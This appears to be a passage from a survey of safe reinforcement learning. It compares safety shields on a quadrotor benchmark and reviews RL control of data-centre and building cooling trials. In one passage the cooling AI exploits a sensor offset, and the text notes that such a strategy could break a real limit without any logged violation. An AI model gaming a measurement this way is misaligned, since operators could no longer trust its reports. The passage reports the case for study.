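| Projection | −0.25 / 26% | −0.31 / 47% | −0.34 / 46% |
| Masking | −0.16 / 3% | −0.43 / 57% | −0.25 / 28% |

No shielded policy violated the safety rule. Replacement performed best on average across the five algorithms, but masking was the best shield for TD3 and the worst for continuous PPO. For continuous PPO, rewards varied by about 0.1 between runs, so the gap between the safe controller and projection may be due to chance.

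Masking never changes a proposed action, so Krasowski and colleagues calculated its intervention rate by comparing the size of the safe action set during an episode with its size when the quadrotor is at rest in the right place. A 3 per cent rate under masking therefore does not measure the same thing as a 5 per cent rate under replacement.

Penalising unsafe proposals usually helped. For continuous PPO with random replacement, the penalty cut the intervention rate from 23 to 10 per cent and raised the reward from −0.39 to −0.28, but it slightly lowered the reward for TD3 with the same shield.

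PPO with a fixed list earned slightly more reward without a shield than with the best shield in the table, and its recorded violation value without a shield was 0.00. Even if it had no violations, 30 independent episodes would leave an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on its violation rate. Krasowski and colleagues observed that unshielded learners kept violating the rule during training after their performance had levelled off.

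Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless engineers already had a suitable controller, partly because small numerical errors could leave its optimisation problem without a solution. That advice now looks too general, because Markgraf and colleagues later explained why projection can hide better actions from a learner and showed that penalties and an additional critic can largely fix this. The benchmark was also small, with only six numbers describing the state of its quadrotor. It remains useful mainly as an example of a fair comparison, because it used the same safe set for every shield and reported rewards, interventions and violations together.

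### What benchmark gains leave out

Shie Mannor and Aviv Tamar, two RL researchers at the Technion in Israel, doubt that such comparisons bring the field much closer to practical use. Mannor and Tamar (2023), in *Towards Deployable RL*, criticise five habits:

- Researchers adjust their methods to popular benchmarks. The best methods for Atari games differ from the best ones for simulated walking robots, and success at either has no clear value elsewhere.
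- They concentrate on how many steps a learner needs. In practice, computing can be cheap compared with engineers' time, and someone first has to decide what the states, actions and rewards should be.
- Their theory often covers small, finite problems that no real system has.
- Teams with larger networks or more time for tuning get better results, which makes it hard to tell whether their idea was better.
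- They publish impressive single experiments and almost never report failures.

A shield benchmark can have all five problems. It may reward a method for a slightly higher return on the quadrotor without counting the weeks an engineer needed to compute the safe set.

Mannor and Tamar propose "challenges" in place of benchmarks. A challenge is a problem that a group of researchers or a company wants solved, and progress on it has value whichever algorithm achieves it. Its organisers have to define a measure of real progress. Participants have to explain the limits of their methods and report their computing power, so that each method can be compared with others that use a similar amount. Mannor and Tamar also want theory papers to address specific challenges and engineers to publish reusable solutions for recurring problems such as testing and debugging. For delivery robots, a challenge might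 be to deliver post in a working office for three months with fewer complaints than the current service and no more collisions.

Their paper is an opinion piece, and they deliberately name no examples, so readers cannot check how common these habits are. Their statement that RL was "uneconomical to deploy" also needs qualifying, given the systems at Cursor and Lyft that Behdin and colleagues describe.

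Benchmarks make it easier than challenges do to find out why a method works. Krasowski and colleagues could repeat every training run ten times and change one component at a time. A team that controls a real building has only that building to test on, so it may never learn which part of a successful method was responsible. The best-documented trials of RL for cooling had this problem.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

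Large buildings cool their air with chilled water, and the controller decides how many chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run and at what settings. Low energy use is an easy reward to define. The safety limits protect the equipment and keep the occupants comfortable.

In 2017, Google began letting an AI system directly control the cooling of some of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the system received readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose the actions with the lowest predicted energy use. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence. Two separate checks, one in the cloud and one at the data centre, compared the remaining actions with safety limits. If the system broke a limit, control passed to a neutral state, and operators could return to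 the old rules at any time.

The developers restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting lower savings. Efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better after nine months. A historical baseline is weak evidence, however, because the comparison also includes gains from any other improvement made in the meantime. Gamble and Gao also do not report the number of violations.

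It is uncertain whether this system counts as RL. The article never uses the term, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed RL because it has no public primary source. But a later team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane describes its own RL algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

That team, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested its controller at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, such as water temperatures. Every five minutes, it took these steps:

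1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the limits on actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the sensor readings for each combination over the next 15 minutes.
3. It discarded every combination that might break a limit on the readings.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use, and in 5 per cent of cases tried another promising one.

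For an upper limit $u$, a combination passed the third step only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction and $\sigma$ measures how much the ten networks disagreed. With a limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C), a prediction of 44.5 passes if the disagreement is 0.3 degrees and fails if it is 0.8. The controller could guarantee the limits on actions, but it could satisfy the limits on readings only as far as the predictions were right.

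The building's old controller took over if no combination remained. It also took over if the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerable amount, and an operator then had to switch the AI back on. The controller had one minute to decide.

The comparison was much stronger than the one for the data centres. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling demand. They also tuned the old controller before the trial, which made it harder to beat.

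| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Energy saved against the tuned controller | about 9% at one site and 13% at the other |
| Limits on sensor readings | the AI met them most of the time, at a rate comparable to the old controller |
| Data | about 300 examples a day |
| Conditions | savings shrank in hot weather and at high demand |

Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they do not show the savings over a whole year. The AI could also pass without meeting every limit, since the old controller broke some too, partly because people had set certain limits too tightly. Requiring a new controller to be no worse than the present one is a practical minimum, but it allows the new one to have the same faults.

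The trials also show how engineers can find wrongly blocked actions without knowing the true safe set. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the two controllers' decisions. Several times, the old controller took actions that the AI would also have taken if its limits had allowed them. The team and Trane then relaxed those limits. On other occasions, conflicting limits left the AI with no permitted action.

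The first networks had a low average error in predicting energy use, but they were useless for choosing an action. The old controller had almost always used the same settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand alone. The researchers therefore checked whether the predictions changed correctly when they changed one setting, for example from two chillers to one.

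A violation count depends on the sensors in the same way. A sensor inside a chiller sometimes read 2 °F higher than the sensor used to check whether the building met its limit of 45 °F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, and the water then met the limit. If the sensor used for the check had been the faulty one, the same strategy could have broken the real limit without a violation appearing in the log.

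Luo and colleagues could not say which of their many adjustments mattered, because testing each one would have taken too long.

### Newer trials

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11 per cent of the studies had applied RL in a real building. Reported savings are also hard to compare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a review in which machine learning cut energy use by 2 to 89 per cent and simple rules of thumb cut it by 5 to 90 per cent. These savings were measured against different baselines, and the ranges are too wide to show which approach is better.

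*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim and Pergantis, 2025) reports a trial in an occupied house in a cold climate. RL controlled the heating for one month, and model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the house, controlled it for another. The two needed similar amounts of data, and RL took less effort to set up. But RL kept the house cooler, especially while still adapting, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

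A colder house needs less heating, so energy use alone would have made the controller that left the house uncomfortable look efficient. Temperature alone can also be misleading. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes an RL controller that matched an ideal predictive controller on temperature in simulation but used 29 per cent more energy.

The three complaints directly measure what the occupants disliked, but only roughly, since some people complain sooner than others. The number of hours below an agreed temperature would be easier to compare between houses. With one house and one month per method, differences in weather could also explain part of the result. Mulayim and Pergantis list starting safely as one of RL's remaining difficulties, which fits the discomfort in the adaptation phase.

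*From Data to Valves* (November 2026) describes a system that keeps learning in the building it controls. Every five minutes, one component predicts the temperature of each room, and an RL agent sets the valves within a fixed safety envelope. A third component estimates what would have happened without the agent, so the operators can judge whether it helped. The agent needs no simulator. It learns each night from recorded data, and this training runs on a device in the building.

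Such an estimate lets the agent work every day, whereas Luo and colleagues had to run the old controller on half the days. But the calculated savings are only as reliable as the estimate. If a building would have used 100 units of energy without the agent and the estimate is 105, an agent that saves nothing appears to save almost 5 per cent. Operators can check for this error by running the old controller on a few randomly chosen days and comparing the estimate with metered use.
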